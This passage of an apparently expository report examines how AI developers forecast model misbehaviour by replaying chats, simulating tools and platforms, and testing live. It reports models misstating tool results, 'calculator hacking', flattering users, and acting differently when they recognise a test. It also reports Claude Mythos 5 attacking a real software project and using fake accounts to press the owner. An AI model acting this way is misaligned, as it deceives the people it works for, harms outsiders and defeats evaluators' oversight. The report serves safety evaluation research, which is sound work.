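The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, and replaced them on 20 April after making the simulation more realistic. GPT-5.4 was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. Six of the 20 forecasts show how much the results varied.

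| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly. Its worst prediction was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, about 21 times the predicted rate.

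OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Brunswik's warning about his own correlation of 0.99 applies here too, because the rates cover such a wide range that large errors hardly lower the correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome. Using GPT-5.2's old rates as the forecast gives about 0.87, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more common than others in every version.

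The researchers had planned for this by registering a comparison with the forecast that nothing would change. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the number of cases that the graders later found:

```
score  =  −[ k × ln p  +  (N − k) × ln(1 − p) ] / N
```

In this formula, *p* is the forecast rate and *k* is the number of flagged replies among *N*. A lower score is better. For each of the 20 categories, the researchers subtracted the no-change forecast's score from the simulation's, then averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the researchers recalculated the average for every possible combination of plus and minus signs. In 66% of the combinations, the average favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed average did (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that the simulation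 beat the no-change forecast.

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but the score gives most weight to common misbehaviour and very large errors. Its loss on fabricated facts cancelled its gain on false claims about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. However, the no-change forecast was by definition badly wrong in those categories, and nobody can identify them before release.

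A developer deciding whether to release a model may care more about what will get worse than about exact rates. Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's *challenging prompts* predicted the direction of change. The challenging prompts are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and OpenAI uses them in its system cards. Across nine kinds of forbidden content and three successive releases, there were 27 changes in rate, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts for 7 (54%).

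This is the best result in the paper, but it comes from few cases. The challenging prompts were wrong six times, three of them on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. That is a weakness of a small test set. But the simulated rates for extremism were only one or two per 100,000, so the simulation's three correct predictions there probably depended on a few flagged replies. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times.

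One can also forecast rates from the challenging prompts by fitting a line between each model's past test scores and its past rates in real use. The simulation beat these forecasts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The strength of this result depends on the version of the simulation's forecasts. Those from before the release did not significantly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.13), but those from April did (p = 0.006). After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found mistakes in the figures for both baselines. Correcting them made the simulation look worse in both comparisons, and the researchers say the final result against the challenging prompts no longer counts as confirmation.

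The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has had only one real case to find: calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and which OpenAI discovered after release. When the researchers later simulated that release, the audit found it, although the old conversations contained no examples. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and the audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20 cases. The conclusion assumes that the audit never misses a type with ten or more cases, and one success isn't enough to establish that.

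### Errors from the copied environment

A forecast can miss because people ask the new model different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the new model will work. Williams and colleagues separated the two for GPT-5.4 by running it on GPT-5.2's prefixes and, after release, on its own. The forecast's error is then the product of two ratios:

```
forecast       replay on old prefixes     replay on new prefixes
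---------  =  ------------------------ × ------------------------
real rate      replay on new prefixes           real rate
```

In the first ratio, only the prefixes differ, while the model and the simulated environment stay the same, so it measures the effect of a change in use. In the second, the prefixes come from the same traffic and only the environment differs. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the replay on new prefixes gives 10, and the replay on old prefixes gives 15. Using old prefixes raises the forecast by half, but inaccuracies in the simulated environment cut it to a quarter, so the real rate is about 2.7 times the forecast of 15. The two errors partly cancel, as some did in the study.

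Flaws in the copied environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst of the 20 forecasts would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the one that serves ChatGPT's users, an engineering shortcut that has since been fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search today doesn't return what it returned last month. Calculator hacking needs a browser, so a difference in how the browser worked may have suppressed it in the replay.

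The change in prefixes caused only small errors, partly because many of the same people were using the same app a few weeks later, with a somewhat better model. The choice of weeks still mattered. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers sampled from long periods and now think the most recent conversations would have been better.

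An evaluator can measure how much of the error comes from the environment before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations and comparing the results with what it actually did in them. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median error from this source of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The company now also compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, which cancels out only the distortions that affect both models equally. If the new model uses its browser far more than the old one, for example, a badly copied browser will distort the new model's results more.

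OpenAI has not always checked its forecasts afterward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy, counting the model alone without other safeguards. When the GPT-5.6 card came out, OpenAI wrote that it had since changed the simulation too much to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. The new card forecast 8.6 in 100,000 for harassment, but the two cards don't show how much of the difference is due to the model rather than to the new simulation.

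One check since then has been encouraging. OpenAI simulated its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol for coding and forecast increases in actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without approval. When the company monitored its staff's real use, it saw increases of similar size.

### Replaying public chats

Outside evaluators can't draw prefixes from ChatGPT's logs, but they can use WildChat. Its million conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of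 two models behaved better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is surprisingly good for chats two or three years old. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's chain of thought, which the graders use to judge whether a false statement was deliberate. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

The old chats are a much poorer guide to tasks where a model uses tools over many steps. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories closest to such tasks as in the others. About two thirds of the conversations it used had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

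They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, which no company could do with its private logs. A model from OpenAI judged whether each reply to 10,000 prompts was misaligned. Eleven of the 15 models also had scores from Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that invents long scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday chats may reveal a general tendency that carries over to high-stakes situations, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday failings. They also worried that the judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also from OpenAI and could share the same bias.

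An outsider can therefore use public chats to get a rough idea of which failures are common and which models do better. But only OpenAI could check how accurate that idea is, because only OpenAI had the real rates. Nobody has published the same check for another company's models.

### Running the method on @grok threads

xAI could replay requests to Grok's public account in much the same way. At the rate of late August 2025, the account posted about 630,000 replies a day, so one day's traffic would supply nearly as many prefixes as OpenAI's sample for GPT-5.4.

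The prefix would be the request and the thread above it, including the pictures. xAI should draw it from all requests, including those that the old version ignored, because the new version might answer them. It should also expect many requests about the same post, since Bobek and colleagues found that their 169,137 requests were about only 69,157 distinct posts. Results from the same thread tend to be alike, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of replies.

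Outsiders would have to rebuild the prefixes from public posts. The obvious source is @GrokSet, Migliarini and colleagues' collection of about 1.1 million posts. To protect users, the researchers replaced names with neutral labels and removed links from the text. That is reasonable for studying conversations, but it makes them less useful as test cases. A model can't check a claim about a politician whose name has been replaced, or assess an article without the link. Even with private chats, OpenAI suspected that removing personal details had led the grader to flag fabrications where there were none. Bobek and colleagues' sample includes at most the request, the reply and the post directly above, without the rest of the thread.

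The new model would then need the bot's instructions, filters and tools. Search is the hardest part to reproduce, because a replay a month later would find corrections that weren't online when people asked, so xAI would have to save the search results along with the thread. It would also have to run the replay through the same code as the live account, because that code can contain faults like the one behind the Hitler posts of July 2025.

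The old bot's answers would also remain in the threads. If the old version had refused one user's request for a picture, that refusal would be in the new version's context when it replied to the next user, and the new version might refuse too. ChatGPT prefixes have the same problem because they include the old model's earlier replies. But several people can call on Grok in one thread, so its answer to one user can influence how it responds to another.

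The graders would have to judge pictures as well as text. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be harmless if she requested it and abusive if a stranger did, so the graders need to know who posted the original photograph and who made the request.

The final check would be easier for Grok than for ChatGPT. If xAI published its forecasts before release, outside researchers could compare them with Grok's public replies, as long as they collected the replies before X or the users deleted them. For ChatGPT, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI to report the real rates.

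The method would probably work well for ordinary text requests. Requests for information and fact-checks made up more than half of Bobek and colleagues' sample, and a new version of the model is unlikely to change their mix much. xAI could learn from a replay whether the new version invents more facts or insults more people.

### New features and imitation

Replay would have been much less useful against the wave of undressing requests on X in December 2025, partly because OpenAI's studies left out images. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with attachments for technical reasons, and OpenAI still excluded conversations with images and other media from its GPT-5.6 forecasts. The same rule on X would remove every request to edit a photograph.

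Suppose xAI had solved that problem and replayed 100,000 requests from November through the version of Grok with the new editing features. If one request in 10,000 asked Grok to undress someone, and Grok complied with 30% of them, the replay would have produced about three such pictures. If the share of these requests then rose to one in ten, the same number of real requests would have produced 3,000 pictures, a thousand times the forecast. The largest error from changing prefixes in OpenAI's study was about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method still works after a sudden change in what a product lets people do.

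A larger random sample would not help, because undressing requests would still make up the same share of it as they did in November. xAI could search months of logs for 1,000 such requests and replay only those. This would estimate the compliance rate at 30%, give or take 3 points, which xAI could multiply by several possible shares of future use. Replay can measure *h*, the model's chance of causing harm in a given situation, well even when it can't predict how often the situation will arise. For features with no history, xAI could take real threads with photographs and add the new kind of request. The threads would still be a fair sample, but someone would have to invent the requests.

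Imitation is a separate problem, and a replay of single replies can't capture it. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. That finding comes from private chats, where a bad answer can influence only the person who receives it. On X, other users see the picture and may ask for one too. If each published picture leads to *a* further requests on average, and Grok complies with a share *h* of them, the total is:

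```
harmful pictures per original request  =  h + a×h² + a²×h³ + ...  =  h / (1 − a×h)
```

The formula holds as long as *a* × *h* is below 1. Suppose the old version complied with 5% of requests and the new one complies with 30%. A replay would predict six times as many harmful pictures. If each picture leads to one further request, the real increase is about eightfold. If each leads to three, the increase is about 51-fold. In that case, each harmful picture leads to an average of 0.9 more with the new version, compared with 0.15 with the old one. No published study of Grok has measured *a*, and it probably changes with the news and with how widely X shows the pictures.

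Replaying image requests can also cause harm. An insulting reply from a new model stays in a log, but if the model complies with a request to undress a woman in a photograph, it creates a new sexualised picture of a real person who never agreed to it, even if nobody publishes it. xAI could reduce this risk by replacing the photographs with similar ones of consenting adults. It could also stop the replay once the language model has called the image tool, and count the call as compliance. The second method is simpler, but it would miss refusals by the image tool and sexualised pictures produced from harmless instructions.

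## Making a simulated platform realistic enough

A replay includes only what happened before the bot's answer. If the new model searches for something the old one never looked up, or if its picture would have prompted requests from other users, there is no record to replay. The evaluator then needs a simulated copy of the platform where those events can happen.

### What a copy of X must contain

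For a public bot like Grok, the copy has five parts. A replay already needs the first three.

| Part | Where the evaluator can get it | What a poor copy does to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Thread and images | Saved threads, with the original pictures and a note of who posted them | "Put her in this" loses its meaning |
| Retrieved posts | Search results saved at the time of the request | The model finds corrections that nobody had written yet |
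| Instructions and filters | The code that runs the live account | The test misses faults like the one behind the Hitler posts |
| Other users | Nowhere, so someone has to invent their reactions | Nobody copies a request, or everybody does |
| A feed that selects posts | X's ranking system, or a simpler substitute | A harmful picture reaches far too many people or too few |

An evaluator doesn't need to simulate other users or the feed to test whether Grok will alter a stranger's photograph. Testing whether one altered picture leads to many more requires both, because that depends on who sees the picture and what they ask for next.

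The parts of the simulation also have to be consistent with each other. An evaluator who replaces the woman in a photograph with a consenting adult has to change any replies that mention the original woman's name or hair. Otherwise the replies will contradict the picture, which rarely happens on X.

### Simulating tools for a coding agent

Grok's search results change from hour to hour, which makes them hard to copy. OpenAI has worked on a harder version of this problem with Codex, its coding agent. An *agent* is a model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools. A Codex session can include hundreds of tool calls, in which the model reads files, runs programs or contacts other services. Each result depends on the state of computers outside the conversation, and OpenAI often can't rebuild that state. It also can't let an unreleased model work on live systems, because the model might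 leak or delete something during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.4, make up the result of each tool call. They used about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI's own staff, sampled at random from those for which the company had a complete copy of the code. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that the same call could get the same result, including failures such as a lost connection
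- the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator could really run any command that needed nothing from outside
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

To test how real the results looked, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 pairs of sessions that were identical except for the last turn, which was real in one and simulated in the other. GPT-5.4 had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four.

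The target is 50% because a judge who sees no difference has to guess. A higher score would be worse, because a judge who picked the simulated ending as the real one 80% of the time could tell the two apart but would have the wrong idea of what real sessions look like. A score of exactly 50% can also result from two opposite faults that cancel out, for example if the judge always catches simulated searches but always mistakes simulated error messages for real ones.

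There are three reasons to be cautious about the 49.5%. The judge and the simulator were the same model, so the judge may have missed oddities that it would produce itself. The researchers had also tuned the instructions for both over eight rounds, alternating between the two, so the simulator had been repeatedly adjusted against this particular judge. Finally, GPT-5.4 produced the original ending and GPT-5.5 the replayed one, a difference that a sharp judge might have noticed even if the tools were perfect.

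A more basic limit is that even a perfect judge would barely notice if the simulation got rare events wrong. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 real sessions and never does it in the simulation. The judge recognises the real session whenever the dangerous act appears, and guesses the rest of the time:

```
share of correct answers  =  0.001 × 100%  +  0.999 × 50%  =  50.05%
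```

The evaluator would need about four million pairs to distinguish this from guessing. Calculator hacking was even rarer, so this kind of test would have missed it too.

Comparing how often the model misbehaves with real and with simulated tools is more informative. When Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own old sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had with real ones. In Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the models under test could not reliably tell a simulated coding job from records of real use.

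xAI could give a simulator of Grok's search tool much the same aids, except that an archive of posts up to the moment of each request would serve better than read-only access to today's X.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In Brunswik's terms, the problem is a failure to sample representative situations, because signs of a test appear in nearly every test situation and hardly any real ones. On X, such a sign might be an account with no followers that posts a studio portrait and, a minute later, asks Grok to edit it.

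If *r* is the share of situations in which the model recognises a test, then:

```
harm rate  =  r × (harm rate when it does)  +  (1 − r) × (harm rate when it doesn't)
```

A model might make a harmful picture 4% of the time when it classifies a request as a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, the evaluator will measure a harm rate of 4.2%, but the rate in use will be 19.2%.

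Williams and colleagues estimated how easy tests are to recognise by giving complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking whether each was a test or real use. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the conversations in each group of traditional tests, but only 5.38% of real ones. Its reasoning suggested it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

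Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones, with rates within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on this and two other measures of awareness. One of the other measures was how often the model's own reasoning mentioned a test. It did so in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend), and in 0.018% of real conversations. These figures are much lower than 99%, probably because a detector required to give a verdict looks for signs that a model busy with a task ignores. The true *r* for traditional tests could lie anywhere between the two.

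Some models may be reacting to a prompt's layout without recognising anything about their situation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) scored how well 37 open-weight models could tell tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.714 on ordinary transcripts, while people had scored 0.819 in an earlier study. The researchers then used a factorial design, presenting both tests and real requests in a benchmark format and a casual one. The best score fell to 0.622, and one model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

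The factorial design made format useless as a cue, as it did for the single-cue judge in Brunswik's lens model. The result matters to anyone studying how much these models understand about their situation, but less to an evaluator. Her tests probably do have the usual format, and a model that reacts to the format will distort her results whether or not it understands why.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

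Nayan and colleagues also gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. Without an introduction, the models complied with 18.0% of the requests on average. When told that a grader would assess the response, they complied with 13.2%, as one would expect if models behave better when watched. But they complied with even fewer, 12.2%, when told that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical made little difference on average, though it raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

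The same study also found an effect in the other direction when the researchers artificially strengthened or weakened a pattern in one model's internal activity that distinguished tests from real use. Pushing the model towards "test" made it comply with more harmful requests, and pushing it towards "real use" made it comply with fewer, by up to 7.5 points in each case. Across all the models, the various measures of awareness were barely related, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's score on one awareness test to predict how much its safety results will shift.

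In a much more serious case, in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the owner to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated.

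Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. A model working on a long task periodically replaces its older notes with a summary. The researchers stopped the run just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 statements to the summary, indicating that the project's maintainer was a real person who had no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue with simulated tools.

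Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even when given all 16 factual statements about the target. The statements did change its answers to direct questions. After about four of them, it said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, so an evaluator who had only interviewed the model would have misjudged what it would do. When the researchers also added an instruction under the heading "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

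This seems to contradict Nayan and colleagues, whose models became more cautious when the prompt called the situation real, but the two experiments were very different. Nayan and colleagues sent single requests to fairly small models. The institute chose one powerful model because it had already misbehaved, and restarted it when it was about to act. People find it easier to turn down a bad plan than to abandon one they have nearly finished, and something similar may be true of models. Neither experiment suggests that models in general behave worse when told that a situation is real.

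The institute's researchers distinguish evaluation awareness from *simulation awareness*, a model's recognition that its surroundings are artificial. Simulation awareness can make a test overstate the danger, because a model that treats its victims as imaginary may do things it would not do to real people. Evaluation awareness can have the opposite effect, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well.

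Both problems came up when the researchers tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises. Language models simulated everything outside the model being tested, so no action could reach a real system.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which its reasoning stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
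| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always recognised the simulation. The researchers left Astra out of their replays of the July incident for the same reason. Mythos 5 attacked most often but seldom called its tools fake, so recognising the simulation doesn't explain its attacks.

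The zero for Claude Opus 5.5 is ambiguous as well. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Anthropic thinks changes in training reduced the biased reasoning behind such incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are better aligned or just better at spotting the test. To find out, someone would have to make the exercises more lifelike until the newer models stopped suspecting a test, then see whether the attacks came back.

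A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been guesses prompted by the question.

Suspecting a test probably improves some models' conduct, but the size of the effect varies too much for anyone to correct a score for it. The institute recommends treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that nothing is real. That seems right, because in July Mythos 5 said that real people were not real. Good conduct in a test that the model has recognised deserves much less weight.

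None of these experiments involved a public bot or an image editor. Before relying on a simulated version of X, an evaluator could mix simulated threads with real ones and ask the model which are which. If the model can't distinguish them, she has at least removed the most obvious signs that a thread is simulated.

### Platforms populated by language models

The copy still has no users who see a picture and ask for one like it. Some researchers use language models to play these users. Each simulated user gets a *persona*, a description of a person or account, and decides what to like, share or write.

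In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play 13,835 users of X. In each of 20 rounds, every simulated user saw 40 real posts and could like, comment, repost or follow. To find out how to get people to engage with reliable news, the researchers replaced two or four of the posts with news for some users. They compared the results with an earlier experiment in which real people on YouTube got more news in their recommendations.

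| | Increase in news shown | Increase in news as a share of activity | Effect per point of extra news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two posts replaced | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
| Simulation, four posts replaced | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
| Real people on YouTube | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

The simulation got the direction right and came close on the effect per point. But the comparison was between likes and reposts on one site and videos watched on another, so some of the agreement may be luck. The effect per point also fell as the simulated users saw more news, so it might have been lower still at the amount of news in the YouTube experiment.

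The most dramatic result, which no human experiment supports, came from moving two news posts to the top of the feed. This raised engagement with news to about 60 times its level in an unaltered feed. Li and colleagues warn against trusting the size of this effect. Even in the unaltered feed, the simulated users gave 70% of their responses to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model receives all 40 posts as one long text and tends to give more weight to some positions in it. An evaluator who used such a simulation to predict how far an abusive picture would spread might mostly be measuring how GPT-4o-mini's responses depend on a post's position in the text.

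The simulation also left out replies, quote posts and images, which make up abuse of Grok on X. The feed did not adapt to what users did, so it couldn't make one kind of post more visible as that kind became popular.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) applied a stricter check to a simulation of the messaging service Telegram. A language model played 100 channels that post about conflict in the Middle East, each based on a real channel's posts from March to May 2025. The researchers then ran the simulation for June to August and compared it with the real channels' posts from those months. The war between Iran and Israel began on 13 June. The researchers fed in the real posts of 20 state-run channels, but never told the simulated channels that there was a war or that they should post more.

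The simulated channels still responded to the conflict, and their daily number of posts about it correlated at 0.86 with the real number, compared with 0.64 for a simple formula that scaled activity with the state channels' output. However, on the first day of the war the real channels posted 10.6 times as much about the conflict as on a typical day the week before, while the simulated ones posted only 2.2 times as much. This was partly because the simulated channels already discussed the conflict too much, in 52% of their messages compared with 27% for the real ones. When the researchers partly corrected this, their first-day increase grew to threefold.

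An error like this would be serious on X, because the wave of undressing requests in December 2025 was also a sudden surge. A simulation that responded as weakly would have predicted only a fraction of the requests. But the simulated channels copied one another too much. Among messages that at least one channel forwarded, 3.2% spread to four or more channels, compared with 1.1% in reality. Because the simulation underestimates some kinds of crowd behaviour and overestimates others, an evaluator couldn't correct its figures by multiplying them by a constant.

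Antonakaki and Ioannidis also found that they couldn't set rates by instructing the model. Small changes in the wording of the instructions moved the share of forwarded messages between 2% and 24%, so they fixed the number of forwards outside the model and let it choose only which messages to forward. The same approach would suit a simulation of X, where the evaluator could take the number of image requests from real traffic, or try several numbers, and leave only the wording to the model.

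### The simulated users' shared habits

A deeper objection is that a single language model plays every user. A program scored 0.96 at telling TeleTwin's posts from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing. By the researchers' measure, the simulated posts were also about 40 times as uniform in meaning as the real ones. Real crowds include people with odd ideas, and on X it may take only one of them to invent a request that thousands of others copy.

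Adding more simulated users won't solve this problem. GPT-4o-mini played all 13,835 users in Li and colleagues' study, so the study has a sample of one model. Its narrow margins of error cover how the results might vary with another set of personas played by GPT-4o-mini, but not with a different model. The psychologists whom Brunswik criticised similarly left out the uncertainty from their choice of faces.

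*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that simulated discussions often drift towards agreement and lose the conflict found on real platforms. But *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) reports that models favour similar users more strongly than people do, and attributes polarisation in simulated platforms to the way researchers write the personas. A researcher could therefore produce a peaceful platform or a divided one without meaning to.

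Researchers acknowledge that they have too little evidence that simulated users resemble real ones. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) points out that many studies assume simulated populations have the same attitudes as real ones, though nobody has convincingly shown this. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) calls the situation a "validation crisis" and compares comments written by models with those written by real users. An evaluator could test simulated requests to Grok in the same way, by hiding the last request in a real thread and checking how often a simulated user asks for something similar.

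Abuse is probably the hardest behaviour to simulate. Developers train most models to avoid cruelty, so a model playing a user who wants to humiliate a stranger may refuse or produce a mild version. The simulated users would then behave better than real ones, and the platform would look safer than it is. Li and colleagues dropped the simulated users who never did anything. This could matter too, because people who only look at pictures are part of the audience that makes a public image harmful.

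These simulations are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting totals. If harmful pictures spread much less in the simulation when Grok's replies stay out of the main feed, and this holds with several models simulating the users, xAI has a reason to test the change in a small trial with real people.

A good test of a simulation would be whether it reproduces the surge in undressing requests on X in December 2025. The evaluator would build the simulation from X's traffic up to November, add the new editing features and see whether these requests increase sharply. The simulated users would have to run on a model trained before the scandal, because a later model's training data may include accounts of it.

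## Testing on the live platform

A replay leaves out how people react to a new model, and a simulation uses invented reactions. Evaluators have to test on the platform itself to see real reactions. The table lists five ways to do this, roughly in order of how much the public sees of the model.

| Method | What it can estimate | Who can run it | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the new model answers live requests, but nobody sees the answers | How often it would misbehave on today's requests | The company | Hardly anyone, except people whose pictures the model alters |
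| Staged release: a small group gets the new model | What that group asks for and receives | The company | The group, and any strangers it asks about |
| Randomised comparison: chance decides who gets which version | The difference the new version makes | The company | The same people, usually in larger numbers |
| Field experiment by outsiders | Effects on people's opinions or behaviour | Researchers with their own accounts or software | The participants, who may not know they are taking part |
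| Audit after launch | Whether a particular failure still happens | Anyone with an account | The whole public, which already has the product |

### Shadow running

In *shadow running*, a company sends each live request to both the old and the new version of a model. Users get the old version's answer, and the company grades the new version's answer without publishing it. Unlike in a replay, xAI wouldn't have to reconstruct old search results, because the new version of Grok would read the thread and search X at the time of the request.

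Because both versions answer the same requests, the company can compare them quite precisely. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, both versions give harmful answers to 50, only the old version does so to another 30, and only the new version to another 10. The harm rates are then 0.8% and 0.6%. The standard error of the difference depends almost entirely on the requests where the two versions disagree:

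```
standard error  ≈  √(30 + 10) / 10,000  ≈  0.06 percentage points
```

Two separate samples of 10,000 requests would give a standard error of 0.12 points, too large to be confident that the new version was better.

Users never see the new version's answers, so shadow running can't show what they would ask next. It also reveals little about unreleased features, because few people will request them. The company has to disconnect the shadow copy from tools that affect the outside world, or the copy might send every email a second time. With image models, shadow running has the same problem as replays, because a sexualised picture of a stranger exists even if nobody publishes it.

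Outside researchers could try a rough version of live testing on Grok. Requests to its public account are visible, so researchers could send them to a Grok model through the API as they appear. The test would lack the account's own filters and code.

### Staged release and randomised comparison

A staged release of a private assistant mostly confines the risk to the people who have the new version. xAI can't confine the risk this way with a public bot like Grok, because someone in the trial can ask it to alter a photograph of someone outside the trial, and everyone on X can see the result.

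A *randomised comparison*, which companies call an A/B test, assigns users at random to the old or new version of the model. Any difference in outcomes beyond chance should then come from the model, as long as users in one group don't affect those in the other. This condition fails on X, where people with the old version see pictures made by the new one and may ask for something similar.

In the imitation example from the discussion of replays, the old version complies with 5% of abusive requests and the new one with 30%. If a comparison gives each version to half the users, both groups see the same pictures, so imitation adds requests equally to both.

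| Further requests prompted by each harmful picture | Increase measured by the comparison | Increase after full release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6-fold | 6-fold |
| 1 | 6-fold | 8-fold |
| 3 | 6-fold | 51-fold |

The comparison gives the same result in every row, so it can't detect imitation. xAI could instead randomise whole countries or language communities, since most imitation probably stays within them. But it would then have perhaps a few dozen groups to compare instead of millions of users, so the margin of error would be much wider.

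A randomised comparison can also fail because the company measures the wrong outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update offline, by hand and in an A/B test with a small number of users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline tests generally looked good and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users.

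The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, it could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test used real conversations with real users, so its situations were largely representative in Brunswik's sense. But OpenAI judged the results by signals such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, which can favour flattery because people often like it. The company had also begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the test rewarded some of the same behaviour that the training had encouraged. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it. With a suitable grader, the company might have found the problem by shadow running, before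 any user received the new answers.

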